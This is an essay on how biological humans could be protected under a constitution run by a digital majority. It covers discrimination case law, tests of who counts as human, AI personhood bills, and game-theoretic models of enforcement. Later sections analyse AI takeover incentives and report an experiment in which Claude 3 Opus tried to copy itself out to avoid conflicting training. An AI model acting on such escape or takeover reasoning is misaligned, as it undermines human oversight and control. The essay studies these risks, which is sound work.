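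Humans could easily complete the first step in the energy case, since virtually everyone who couldn't pay would be human. The third step is less certain. The Czech government failed partly because the tests suited the majority population and took no account of Roma children's circumstances, so they measured ability poorly. An energy meter doesn't have this defect, because human bodies do need more energy, and a state could argue that a uniform price is a reasonable way to ration it. Humans would have to reply that pricing each person's first 120 units cheaply would achieve the same aim with fewer deaths. Whether this argument succeeded would probably depend on how much energy the exemption used, and in the early years it would use most of the supply.

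Another argument in the same judgment may fit humans better. The European Court of Human Rights noted that a state can sometimes violate equality by failing to treat different groups differently. The Roma applicants didn't rely on this because they said their children were in the same position as other children. Humans would argue that their position is different, and that a rule designed for minds without bodies should not apply unchanged to people with bodies.

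An effects test is a general right, so digital minds could use it too. Nearly everyone who benefited from a food subsidy would be human, and a digital taxpayer could cite that statistic in court as evidence of discrimination. A constitution that adopted the European approach would therefore need to declare human subsistence a legitimate aim.

The remedy in *D.H.* was also modest and slow. *Major Conclusions from the D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic Judgment* (Open Society Justice Initiative, 2007) reports that the Court ruled for eighteen Roma children by 13 votes to 4, eight years after they began the case, and awarded each of them €4,000. Humans who couldn't afford energy would need a court that could suspend the price while it heard their case.

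### What AI models wrote when asked for a constitution

*Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) offers some early evidence on whether digital legislators would include human needs in a constitution they drafted themselves. Ricaud and Galushko ran 40 simulated constitutional assemblies with six families of AI models. In each session, one model played all the characters, including an idealist, a libertarian and a secretary. The characters proposed and debated articles, then voted on the secretary's draft. The 40 constitutions contained 627 clauses.

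The prompt asked for the constitution of an "AI nation" in a virtual world, which humans could enter in half of the 40 sessions. Provisions about humans appeared in 9 of the 20 sessions where humans had access and 4 of the 20 where they did not. Only 33 clauses, about 5% of the total, mentioned humans, and 27 of those came from two model families, Mistral and Google's Gemini.

Ricaud and Galushko caution that the prompt described humans as visitors to a world that AI agents owned, and limited the task to the rights and obligations of AI agents. Rules that leave humans out are therefore not evidence that the agents wished them harm. The difference between 9 and 4 sessions is weak evidence that access mattered. If access made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 18% of the time.

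The drafts in the study were written without a request to protect humans. One of the most common provisions guaranteed subsistence as a minimum of computing power, which would not provide humans with food. In response to an instruction to protect vulnerable groups, one draft defined these as "architectures" with limited ability to repair themselves. About 88% of the sessions did prohibit irreversible environmental harm. That might help humans in the oxygen case if judges took "environment" to include the air and not just the agents' shared computing environment.

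Even the rights that the agents gave themselves were often incomplete. Of 86 clauses about terminating an agent, only 18 specified who could do it, and 27 required due process or something similar without naming anyone to provide it. The researchers acknowledge that limiting each constitution to a few short articles may have left little room for such details. If humans relied on a general right to life, someone would still have to supply those details.

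The study provides very little evidence about how digital legislators would treat human fellow citizens. The models were playing assigned roles and had nothing to gain from human land or energy. Some, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Mistral model, were also well behind the best systems of 2026. A more informative experiment would ask models to draft a constitution for a mixed society, list humans among its citizens, and check whether the drafts guaranteed food as often as computing power.

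## Who counts as a biological human

A constitution that reserves food, land or a veto for humans must define who is human. A guarantee's *protected class* consists of the persons it applies to, and whoever decides who belongs to that class can change the guarantee's effect without amending its text.

It is easy to tell who is a biological human today, because only some of the technologies that would blur the boundary exist. Well over 100,000 people have deep brain stimulators, electrodes that treat Parkinson's disease and similar disorders. Implants that read the brain's signals are much rarer. Neuralink, whose implant lets paralyzed people control a computer by thinking, had enrolled 21 people in its trials by January 2026. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

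Nobody has uploaded a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a simulation built from it correctly predicted some of the neurons that make the fly feed. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a working copy would need, such as how connections change with learning. But AI is speeding up research in many fields, so a constitution meant to last should probably account for uploads.

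### Six tests of who is human

Drafters could choose among at least six tests. A person would count as human if:

- the cells of their body carry a human genome (genome)
- their mind runs on a living human brain (substrate)
- a human mother gave birth to them (birth)
- at least one of their parents was on an official register of humans (descent)
- they were on the register themselves on a particular date (fixed date)
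- they declare that they are human (self-identification).

The definition of a biological human so far has been the substrate test. All six tests give the same answer for somebody with an ordinary brain implant, but they give different answers in more unusual cases. Surgeons might replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that do the same work. Scanning a brain to make an upload might destroy the original or leave it alive. Technicians might grow a human body and copy a digital mind into its living brain.

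The table assumes that everyone in it claims to be human, and that anyone who started life as an ordinary human was on the register at the fixed date.

| Hard case | Genome | Substrate | Birth | Descent | Fixed date | Self-identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a brain implant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neurons replaced one at a time | Yes | Until some unclear point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
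| Destructive upload | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Upload whose original survives | No | No | Probably not | Disputed | Probably not | Yes |
| Genetically enhanced child | Depends on the edits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if born later | Yes |
| Digital mind in a grown human body | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on whether a cell donor is a parent | No | Yes |

A genome test is cheap because it needs only a cheek swab, but the swab doesn't test the brain, so somebody whose neurons were all artificial would still pass. The test also needs a cut-off for how unusual a genome may be. Brookings' *Endowed by Their Creator?*, an essay written in 2010, imagines a genetically engineered doll called Vanna who looks like a woman but has no brainstem. Her inventor wants to patent her. The U.S. patent office will not grant a patent on a human being, so the inventor insists that Vanna isn't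 human because her genome overlaps with a human one by only 70%. If judges can exclude Vanna on those grounds, they can later tighten the cut-off and exclude children with many edited genes.

The substrate test fits the reasons for protecting humans better, because living brains need food and oxygen, but it gives odd results in some cases. The same essay mentions a Stanford scientist who was considering breeding mice with brains made entirely of human cells, and it is not obvious that such a brain isn't "human". Gradual replacement of neurons is a bigger problem, because no single replacement changes whether someone counts as human. A legislature could pick a cut-off, such as half, but then a patient could lose the right to vote during surgery. Officials would also have to examine people's brains to apply it.

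Tests based on birth or descent depend on a person's history, which nobody can alter later, though somebody can forge the records. These tests are hard to apply to uploads. An upload remembers being born, and if scanning destroyed the original brain, nobody else can claim the birth certificate. Philosophers have not settled whether the upload is the same person, but a court would have to settle it to decide who gets a pension. If the original survives, the upload's claim looks much weaker, but it might still argue that copying is a kind of parenthood and that it descends from a registered human.

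Registration at a fixed date avoids most of these arguments, but nobody born later could join, so the protected class would be empty in a little over a century. Self-identification is too open, because nothing would stop a billion digital minds from declaring themselves human just before a referendum.

### How a majority could capture the definition

Judges can narrow a protected class by interpretation. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the U.S. Supreme Court held that black Americans descended from slaves, even if free, were not "citizens" under the Constitution and so had none of the rights it gave citizens. Americans reversed the decision only by constitutional amendment, after a civil war. *Human Enhancements and Voting* (Blodgett-Ford, 2021) draws on this history to argue that people whose enhancements make them seem "other" should expect attempts to take away their votes.

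Suppose that 95% of 8.3 billion humans get brain implants because employers expect them, and a digital court then reads "living human brain" to mean a brain with no working computer in it. The protected class would fall to 415 million people without any change to the text of any human right. The court could say, without sounding hostile, that the guarantee was for people left behind by technology, and that people with implants had not been.

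Widening the class works differently. A majority that wanted to defeat a human consent rule could produce new humans who would vote as it wished. If a share *p* of the existing *N* humans opposes an amendment, and everyone votes, the number of loyal newcomers needed to carry it is

*x* > (2*p* − 1) × *N*

If 90% of 8.3 billion humans were opposed, the digital majority would need to add more than 6.6 billion human supporters to outvote them, which would be hard to arrange and even harder to hide. If the human population had shrunk to ten million, with the same share opposed, the majority would need just over eight million. Raising children would be a slow and unreliable way to add them, since children don't always vote as they were taught. Digital minds copied into grown human bodies could vote at once, their makers could choose their loyalties in advance, and they would count as human under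 both the genome and substrate tests.

A strict test of who counts as a biological human keeps out manufactured voters but gives a hostile court more grounds for removing real ones. One partial solution is to make the status hard to lose and slow to gain. The constitution could forbid officials to remove any living person from the register, whatever happened to that person's brain, and require newcomers to have both a living human brain and a registered parent. It would have to define "parent" so that donating a few cells was not enough. Somebody could still raise millions of children in institutions that told them how to vote, but humans would have eighteen years' warning before those children could vote.

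Keeping a separate list of eligible people for each right would also help. Anyone whose body needs food should probably get it, whoever made them and whatever they believe, and the main harm from widening that list is the cost. The list of people who can exercise a veto needs much tighter control, because each newcomer loyal to the digital majority weakens the veto.

### Membership rules in existing law

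Constitutional protection of biological humans depends on who keeps the register of them. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court left control of membership with the minority. Julia Martinez belonged to a Pueblo tribe in New Mexico and had married a Navajo man. The tribe admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Her children had grown up on the reservation, but they could not vote in tribal elections or inherit her home. She sued for sex discrimination, and the Court held that Congress had not authorized federal courts to hear such a case against a tribe.

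A human community that controlled its own membership, as Native American tribes do, could refuse to let a digital legislature redefine it. It could also treat some of its own members badly, for instance by expelling everyone with an implant. Congress can still limit tribes' authority over membership, so they keep it partly because a legislature elected by outsiders chooses not to interfere.

The kind of institution a membership rule serves can affect whether the rule survives a discrimination claim. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for Native Americans at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that deals with tribes. Applicants needed at least one-quarter Native ancestry and membership in a federally recognized tribe. The Court treated the preference as political rather than racial because it favored members of self-governing communities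 with a special legal relationship to the federal government.

Hawaii relied on that reasoning in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) and lost. Only descendants of people who had lived in the islands in 1778 could vote for the trustees of a state agency that ran programs for native Hawaiians. Harold Rice, a rancher whose ancestors had arrived later, challenged the rule. The Court held that the state was using ancestry as a proxy for race, which the Fifteenth Amendment forbids as a condition of voting, and declined to extend *Mancari* to an election for state office.

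A register of humans with a descent rule would look a lot like Hawaii's. It would also resemble the "grandfather clauses" of the American South, which, as Blodgett-Ford explains, excused men from literacy tests if their ancestors could vote before 1867. Those clauses never mentioned race, but they excluded black voters very effectively. Courts might not treat humanity as a race, but a digital court hostile to human voting rolls could cite these cases. Humans might do better to present themselves as a political community with its own government, like a tribe, than as a category of voter within a shared state.

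People whom the categories omit can be barred from office, as in Bosnia. Its constitution, which formed part of the 1995 peace agreement, reserves the three seats of the presidency and the whole upper house for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for either. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favor. It accepted that the arrangement had helped to end a brutal war, but found that this no longer justified excluding everyone else. Bosnia had still not changed the rule fifteen years later.

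A constitution that divided offices between "humans" and "digital minds" could exclude a person with a half-replaced brain, whom both groups might turn away. It would need either a third category or a rule that places everyone in one of the two. Bosnia lets candidates declare their own group. Željko Komšić won the Croat seat in the presidency four times between 2006 and 2022, and many Croat politicians complain that he owed his victories to Bosniak voters. The larger group helped choose the smaller group's representative without anyone having to forge an identity or amend the constitution.

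In the Åland Islands, an autonomous and mostly Swedish-speaking part of Finland, residents need a "right of domicile" to vote for the regional parliament or to own land freely. A child can inherit it from a parent, and other Finnish citizens can apply after living there for five years if they know enough Swedish. Islanders who move away for more than five years lose it. Letting newcomers apply seems fairer than keeping a closed list, and it works because moving to Åland and learning Swedish take people some effort. A digital mind could learn Swedish in an afternoon and move to a server on the islands the same day. A legal definition of humanity that admitted newcomers would need a condition that digital minds couldn't meet so easily, and it is hard to think of one apart from having a living body.

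### Whether enhanced people could have higher moral status

Besides the difficulty of deciding who is human, some philosophers have debated a more worrying possibility, that enhanced people might matter more than ordinary humans. *Moral status* is what makes it wrong, for a being's own sake, to treat it in certain ways. Most people think a person has a higher moral status than a mouse, so it can be permissible to kill a mouse for medical research but not a person.

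Jeff McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), raises a difficulty for those who think people have higher moral status than animals because of their greater mental capacities. They need to explain why a being with far greater capacities than any person wouldn't have higher status still. They could say that status stops rising above some threshold, but many thresholds look arbitrary, and some humans with severe cognitive disabilities would fall below any threshold high enough to exclude animals.

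Allen Buchanan defends a threshold view of moral status in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He argues that people have equal status because they can all respond to reasons and hold each other accountable, and that doing this better does not make someone more of a person. We already accept this, since a brilliant judge has no greater right to life than a mediocre one. Buchanan thinks that anyone who believes in a higher status should explain what it would consist of.

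Nicholas Agar replied in 2013 that our failure to imagine a higher moral status is poor evidence against it. A mouse cannot understand what gives people their status, and we might be equally unable to understand what would give "post-persons" theirs. He argues that because status rises from stones to mice and from mice to people, we should expect that it could rise again. He concludes that creating post-persons would be wrong, because they might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for their own benefit. The inference that status could rise again rests on only two earlier steps, which may have little in common. But a digital majority could accept Agar's premise that a higher status is possible without accepting his conclusion, and it could act on that belief even if it were mistaken.

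Buchanan's view leaves ordinary humans with a problem too, because people of equal moral status can have different legal rights. A ten-year-old has the same moral status as an adult but cannot sign a mortgage. If most citizens became far more capable, they might raise the standard of competence for managing money, consenting to medical treatment or voting, and an ordinary adult might need a guardian. Blodgett-Ford is similarly concerned that unenhanced people could come to be seen as disabled and lose the right to vote. A guarantee for humans should therefore probably forbid competence tests, much as the U.S. Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned literacy tests for voters.

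Howells-Whitaker and Lazar offer a way to separate different treatment from unequal status. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that two capacities make someone a full and equal member of society: a sense of justice and a conception of the good (roughly, an idea of what makes life worth living). They argue that an AI system could in principle have both without being able to feel anything. Such a system would be a person, but they tentatively conclude that it need not receive the same rights as a human, because its identity, its reasons for cooperating and what it needs to survive would be so different. By the same reasoning, humans could have a right to food that digital minds lacked without either group mattering more. But Rawls's capacities would be a risky way to define the protected class, since some humans with severe brain damage have neither.

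In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi tried to prevent the question from arising by proposing a treaty to ban reproductive cloning and any genetic change that children would inherit. They feared that enhanced people would regard ordinary humans as inferiors fit for slavery or slaughter, or that ordinary humans, expecting this, would attack first. Their treaty binds no country, although the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 already bans inheritable genetic changes among its parties. Such a ban would keep the genome test usable for longer, but it would not cover uploads or implants, which don't alter anybody's genes.

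Buchanan objects to such fears on the grounds that a difference in ability need not lead to a difference in rights. History gives some support to both sides. Societies have used imaginary differences to justify slavery, but they have also extended rights to people with serious disabilities. A majority's beliefs about a difference seem to matter at least as much as its actual size.

### Current law on AI personhood

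U.S. law does not recognize AI systems as persons, and some state legislators want to make sure it never does. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, count twelve states with "exclusion bills" since 2022, four of which (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have enacted them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed another such bill 94 to 2. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying or owning property. The bill was still in committee in April 2026. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state was unlikely to regulate AI before the end of the year.

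These laws mostly define who is not a person and do not define "human". Tennessee's legislators considered including both definitions. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) originally defined a human being as "an individual living member of the species, homo sapiens", starting from fertilization. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate replaced this text in April 2026 with a single rule that a "person" does not include AI, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. That rule became law the same month.

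The abandoned definition would have left many hard cases undecided because it didn't explain what makes someone a member of the species. Starting from fertilization would also have made the class easy to enlarge. Frozen embryos can't vote, but a majority could store a billion of them and dilute any fund that the constitution divided equally among humans. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, since *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that states denying personhood to AI have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people.

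The rule that Tennessee did enact is clearer but harsh on uploads. An upload is software, so it would not be a person even if its original had been one. Ohio's bill would probably have the same effect, because its definition of AI, quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*, covers any machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". A court might even apply that definition to someone whose neurons had been replaced one by one.

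Alexander and Caviola think all of these bills are premature. They argue that an AI agent with its own goals might respond to legal incentives. If it could own money or computing power, a judge could punish it by taking them away, whether or not it was conscious. They also argue that legislators cannot settle by vote whether AI systems could be conscious, and that a ban may be hard to undo if it turns out that they could be. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarizes a study of the bills, adds that many share nearly identical wording and that experts on AI or consciousness had little input.

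Supporters of the bills can reply that AI systems might use property and contracts to gain power over humans. Alexander and Caviola acknowledge this risk and the danger of mass-produced voters, but prefer narrower bans, such as one on AI voting. The narrow ban seems to prevent a digital supermajority as well as the broad one does, and it would still let digital minds own property and so have a stake in property rights. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a 2026 political statement with no legal force, instead rejects legal personhood for AI.

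The four acts are ordinary statutes that a later legislature could repeal, so The Regulatory Review's objection that such laws close the question permanently is too strong. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects current social and legal trends to lead eventually to some form of AI personhood, partly because law develops by analogy and corporations already have rights. Humans who wanted a lasting barrier to AI personhood would have to entrench it rather than rely on ordinary statutes.

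Some Minnesota legislators proposed amending the state constitution to say that the right to free speech "does not apply to artificial intelligence" (Minnesota Legislature, *SF 4114*, 2026). *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the dispute. A sponsor, Senator Erin Maye Quade, wanted to stop companies from using free speech as a defense when their chatbots harm people. Critics answered that people use AI to express themselves, so limiting AI speech could silence them too.

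The bill went to a Senate committee on March 4 and got no further. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Constitutional amendments* page lists only a school funding question for the November 2026 ballot. The amendment didn't define "artificial intelligence," so if voters had adopted it, judges would have had to decide what the term meant and whether a Minnesotan who became an upload had lost the right to speak.

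## What enforces a guarantee when its holders cannot

Once a constitution has defined who is human, someone still has to stop the majority from breaking its promises to humans. An *enforcer* is whoever prevents a guarantee from being broken or penalizes those who break it. Humans with few votes, offices or weapons could enforce little themselves, so they would depend on others who had a reason to do it for them.

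James Madison, who later drafted the U.S. Bill of Rights, doubted that writing rights down would achieve much. In *The Federalist* No. 48 (1788), he called written limits on government "parchment barriers". That year he wrote to Thomas Jefferson that real power in America lay with the majority, and that even the most clearly written right would not hold against firm public opposition. His example was habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's imprisonment. If a rebellion alarmed the people as well as the government, he thought, no written prohibition would keep them from suspending it.

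The law professor Daryl Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why powerful people would ever obey a constitution that stands in their way. He argues that the usual answer, courts, is incomplete because judges themselves depend on people with money and guns choosing to obey them. Madison hoped to solve this problem by giving power to people with an interest in protecting a right. This works only if those people keep wanting to protect it and their position is hard to abolish. A veto held by humans easily meets the first condition but may not meet the second, since a majority strong enough to take away humans' rights could probably take away their veto too.

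A constitution is *self-enforcing* if those able to break it prefer to keep it, given what they expect others to do. Humans would need a constitution that digital minds preferred to keep.

### Possible enforcers

At least five kinds of enforcer could protect a human right:

- humans themselves, by striking, withholding money or fighting
- rival factions within the digital majority, each worried about what the others might do next
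- outside guarantors, such as a foreign state bound by treaty
- officials who obey the constitution out of habit or belief
- digital minds designed for the task, which Bostrom and Shulman call treaty bots.

Humans would keep some power as long as they owned things that digital minds wanted. They could move shares or patents to a friendlier country, and governments that wanted the capital would have a reason to treat its owners well. Levinson cites scholars who argue that such competition between local governments helped protect markets in England and the United States. But humans could not move their farms, and a country might accept their money without letting them in.

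A foreign guarantor would have to be strong enough to punish the state that broke its promise. A country run by humans would probably be too weak if digital economies grew much faster than its own. A country with a digital majority might be strong enough, but it would need a reason to enforce the guarantee.

Officials may also obey a constitution because they think they should. Levinson explains obedience mostly by people's interests. Josh Chafetz, another law professor, replied that this overlooks the moral obligation people feel to follow what their community has decided. This sense of obligation is useful because nobody has to pay or threaten officials who feel it to make them obey. But an official who felt bound by the decisions of a mostly digital community would also feel bound by a valid amendment repealing humans' rights. Humans would be safer if officials felt obligated to uphold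 the guarantee itself.

Rival digital factions are the most promising enforcers in that they would already have the votes and weapons. They might also defend humans without caring about them.

### How rival groups restrain a ruler

The standard model of this comes from the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. It treats the defense of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In its simplest form, there is a ruler and two groups, A and B:

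1. The ruler decides whether to violate the rights of one group, both or neither.
2. Each group decides whether to resist, which is costly.
3. If both groups resist, the violation fails and the ruler loses power. If only one resists, the violation succeeds and that group has paid the cost for nothing.

A group that expects to resist alone will give in. The ruler can therefore get away with a violation that the two groups could have stopped together. The ruler can do even better by violating only one group's rights and sharing the proceeds with the other, which then has a reason not to resist.

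The groups can escape this trap if each treats a violation of the other's rights as a signal to resist. They need to agree in advance on what counts as a violation, and a constitution can supply that agreement. Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had moved against the Whig party with the support of its rivals, the Tories. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties joined to remove him, and Parliament then wrote down limits that later monarchs had to respect.

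The monarchy also benefited from those limits. Levinson describes research that links them to cheaper government borrowing, because lenders no longer had to fear that the Crown would refuse to repay. A digital government might likewise keep its promises to human creditors so that it could borrow cheaply, provided that digital lenders believed a government that defaulted on humans could also default on them.

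### Why digital factions might defend humans

Humans under a digital supermajority would be a group whose resistance made no difference. To adapt the model, suppose that a ruler seizes farmland belonging to humans. Two digital factions can stop this only by acting together, at a cost of 1 each. Neither has any interest in humans, but both rely on the general rule against seizing property, and losing that rule later would cost each of them *L*. The probability that tolerating this breach leads to one against them is *p*. Even a faction that is certain of the other's help will act only if

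*p* × *L* > 1

If *L* is 20, *p* has to be above 5%.

The ruler can also offer each faction a bribe *s* out of the assets taken from humans. The condition then becomes

*p* × *L* > 1 + *s*

Bandeira (2024) studies a similar weakness in constitutions generally, which is that the people who enforce them may be self-interested and open to bribes or threats of violence. A threat would have much the same effect here as a bribe, since it leaves enforcers worse off if they resist.

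With *L* at 20 and *p* at 10%, resistance is worth 2 to each faction and costs 1, so a bribe of 1 or more would prevent it. The ruler would have to bribe only one faction, because the other could not act alone. If there were ten such factions and any six could stop the ruler, the ruler would have to bribe five. Humans should therefore prefer a majority with many independent factions to one with two large parties, as long as the factions can still coordinate.

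The factions might not be able to coordinate. If a faction thinks the other will join in with probability *r*, it will act only if *r* × *p* × *L* is greater than 1 + *s*, where *s* is the bribe. In the example, each faction would have to be more than 50% sure of the other with no bribe, and more than 75% sure with a bribe of 0.5. A ruler could defeat the resistance by making each faction doubt the other, perhaps by spreading a rumor that the other had already taken the bribe.

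Levinson adds that such cooperation lasts only if the players are patient and expect to keep dealing with each other. Digital minds might be very patient, since they could live indefinitely. But for a mind running a thousand times faster than a human, a danger five calendar years away is five thousand subjective years away, and by then its faction may have split, merged or changed its goals. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

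### What would weaken their reasons

A sharp legal distinction between humans and everyone else lowers *p*, because rights reserved for humans have fewer defenders than rights everyone shares. If human pensions had their own clause and *p* fell from 10% to 3%, *p* × *L* would be only 0.6, and neither faction would act even if nobody bribed it.

*Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, a paper on the first century of American democracy, finds that the country's constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery. After the Civil War, self-enforcing democracy returned, but only for white males. This history is a warning for biological humans, since a constitutional bargain can evidently hold among the people it includes while leaving others out.

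*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) argues that ordinary people can enforce law by refusing to deal with offenders or by damaging their reputations. This works only if people agree on what deserves punishment, and in the paper's model that requires rules that are clear, stable, open and universal. A clause that protects only humans can be clear, but it isn't universal. Replacing it with a general rule against letting anyone starve would fix that, but factions might then disagree about whether a rising energy price breaks the rule.

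A clear rule that also protects some digital minds might be better. For instance, the constitution could guarantee a fixed amount of energy to everyone who can no longer earn a living, including outdated AI models and slow uploads. A successful model that expected to be obsolete in ten years would then have its own reason to defend the rule. The difficulty is again the resources that the guarantee would require.

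Larger human holdings raise *s* because the ruler has more to share out. The danger would be greatest soon after digital minds gained their supermajority, when humans might still own much of the land and use most of the energy. Later, if humans held 0.01% of a vast economy, a share of their property would hardly be worth taking. Digital factions would also have more wealth of their own at risk, which should raise *L*.

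If humans became relatively poor, there would be less temptation to rob them, but they would be no easier to defend. Humans could improve their chances by giving some digital minds a more direct stake in protecting them. Levinson's example is the U.S. tax deduction for mortgage interest, which mortgage lenders defend alongside homeowners. Similarly, digital companies that grew food for humans or ran their hospitals would lose customers if the ruler stopped paying human pensions. If defending the pensions is worth an extra *b* to such a company, the condition becomes *p* × *L* + *b* > 1 + *s*. The company would have much less reason to defend a human veto, especially one that humans might use against it.

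### Keeping the law for their own sake

The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about *p*. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees expect to offer few skills, so they mostly care whether the locals will respect their property. Hanson argues that if robots keep the peace with humans using the same law they use among themselves, humans could live well on their savings in a world they no longer run. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such a world, in which uploads do nearly all the work.

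In the model's terms, Hanson argues that shared law keeps *p* high. If humans and digital minds own the same kind of shares, recorded in the same registry, a ruler who cancels the humans' shares will frighten every other shareholder. This is a good argument for giving humans ordinary property rather than special pensions, at least where they have a choice.

The comparison with retirement leaves out some of what protects retirees. Local workers have a reason to treat old people decently because they expect to grow old themselves, but digital minds would not expect to become human. A foreign retiree can usually go home or ask an embassy for help, while humans might have no other country to go to.

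Digital minds may also need law less than people do. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture abstract from the University of Oxford, observes that rules are valuable to people partly because people forget things, play favorites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Digital minds without these limitations might decide each case separately, or manage a legal code with a million exceptions. Humans benefit from simple rules because such rules are hard to suspend for one group alone, but digital minds could find it easy to write an exception that removed humans' protection and threatened nobody else.

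This objection seems strong against simple rules but weaker against law in general. Two very intelligent factions that want the same power station still need a way to settle the dispute without fighting. They could use law, which might or might not include humans.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that shared values could be worth far more than shared law. You gain far more from a neighbor who wants you to be happy than from one who cares only about their own pleasures, whatever those pleasures are. By the same reasoning, humans would gain much more from an economy devoted mainly to pleasing them than from trading with the world economy.

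That is surely right about which outcome would be better. But law is useful when some of the majority don't care about humans, and a population that can copy itself quickly may come to include many such minds. A more serious gap in Hanson's argument is that humans could lose everything to rising energy prices even if every digital mind obeyed the same law.

### Giving AI systems private rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a way to give AI systems an early stake in the legal order. They argue that current law leaves humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace.

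In an illustrative version, each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful. If one side attacks and disempowers a peaceful opponent, it gets 4 and the opponent gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking yields 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against an attacking one, so both sides attack and each ends up with 1 instead of 3.

Salib and Goldstein would change this by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They think the main benefit comes from trade, so protection from needless harm would not be enough. An AI system that could keep what it earned would have a continuing income from peaceful dealings with humans, which it would lose if it attacked them.

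The protection humans get from trade depends on how much digital minds gain from it. If the trade is worth 2 a year to digital minds and they discount the future at 10% a year, all future trade is worth 20 to them today. A takeover that gained them 15 but ended the trade would leave them worse off. If machines learn to do most of what humans used to sell, and the trade falls to 0.5 a year, all future trade is worth only 5, and the same takeover would be worth more to them than the trade.

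Trade doesn't guarantee humans a living, even though two sides can gain from it when one of them is better at everything. If a person uses energy that could run 120 digital minds and does work that 50 of them could do, digital minds would get more done by taking the energy.

Digital minds in a supermajority would already have these rights, so granting them could not be a new concession. The proposal could still help if humans adopted it long before the supermajority existed. Levinson notes that people defend arrangements they have invested in, and that their investments tend to grow over time. Digital minds that had held savings and long contracts for decades would have a large *L*. However, their stake in property law might not extend to human property. With a sharp enough legal line between digital and human owners, they could abolish human property and keep their own. AI systems could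 also still use property to gain power over humans.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, also recommends a mutually beneficial contract between humans and AI systems. Sekatskaya argues that threatening AI systems with modification or deletion works only while humans have an advantage in information and physical power, and that they cannot keep this advantage permanently over faster and more intelligent systems. Meanwhile, the threats give AI systems a reason to hide their real aims. Sekatskaya cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus, given an opportunity to escape and information about training that conflicted with its values, tried to copy itself out in 35–80% of trials in one setting. Without that information, it did so in 0.5%.

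The experiment used a contrived situation and a model that is now old, but it suggests that threats can provoke resistance. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems would keep a bargain once they no longer had to fear humans. A contract would also require humans to have something to offer or withhold.

### When a state no longer needs people

Humans might eventually have very little they could withhold from a state that broke its guarantees. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on citizens for labor, taxes and soldiers. AI could weaken all three kinds of dependence without a coup or any hostile act, as employers and governments replace people with cheaper and better machines, one job at a time.

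A strike by half of a state's human workers costs it 40% of its revenue if taxes on human work provide 80% of that revenue, but only 0.5% if they provide 1%. The state also has less financial reason to maintain good schools and hospitals when it doesn't depend on taxing what healthy, educated people earn. Soldiers drawn from the human population may refuse to fire on a crowd because their relatives are in it, but digital soldiers would not have that reason to refuse.

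States that live on oil money offer a partial test of this argument. Some spend generously on their citizens but give them little say in government. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. A government can keep serving its people after it stops needing them, and the institutions and beliefs it starts with seem to matter. But Norwegians still choose their government and staff their army, so the comparison understates the change humans would face.

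Humans might be able to turn their present power into lasting protection before they lose it. Levinson discusses a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that Britain's elite gave the poor this kind of protection in the nineteenth century by extending the vote to them. The poor couldn't threaten revolution forever, and the elite could have withdrawn a mere promise of help once the threat passed. Giving the poor the vote made the promise believable. Levinson asks why the elite couldn't have taken back the vote just as easily. One answer is that the new voters were numerous enough to defend it with their votes. Humans, by contrast, would be trying to lock in their protection while their share of the vote was shrinking.

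A party in power may leave the courts alone because it expects to lose an election someday and need them. Digital parties could respect each other for the same reason, but this bargain would not protect humans, because none of those parties would expect humans to return to power.

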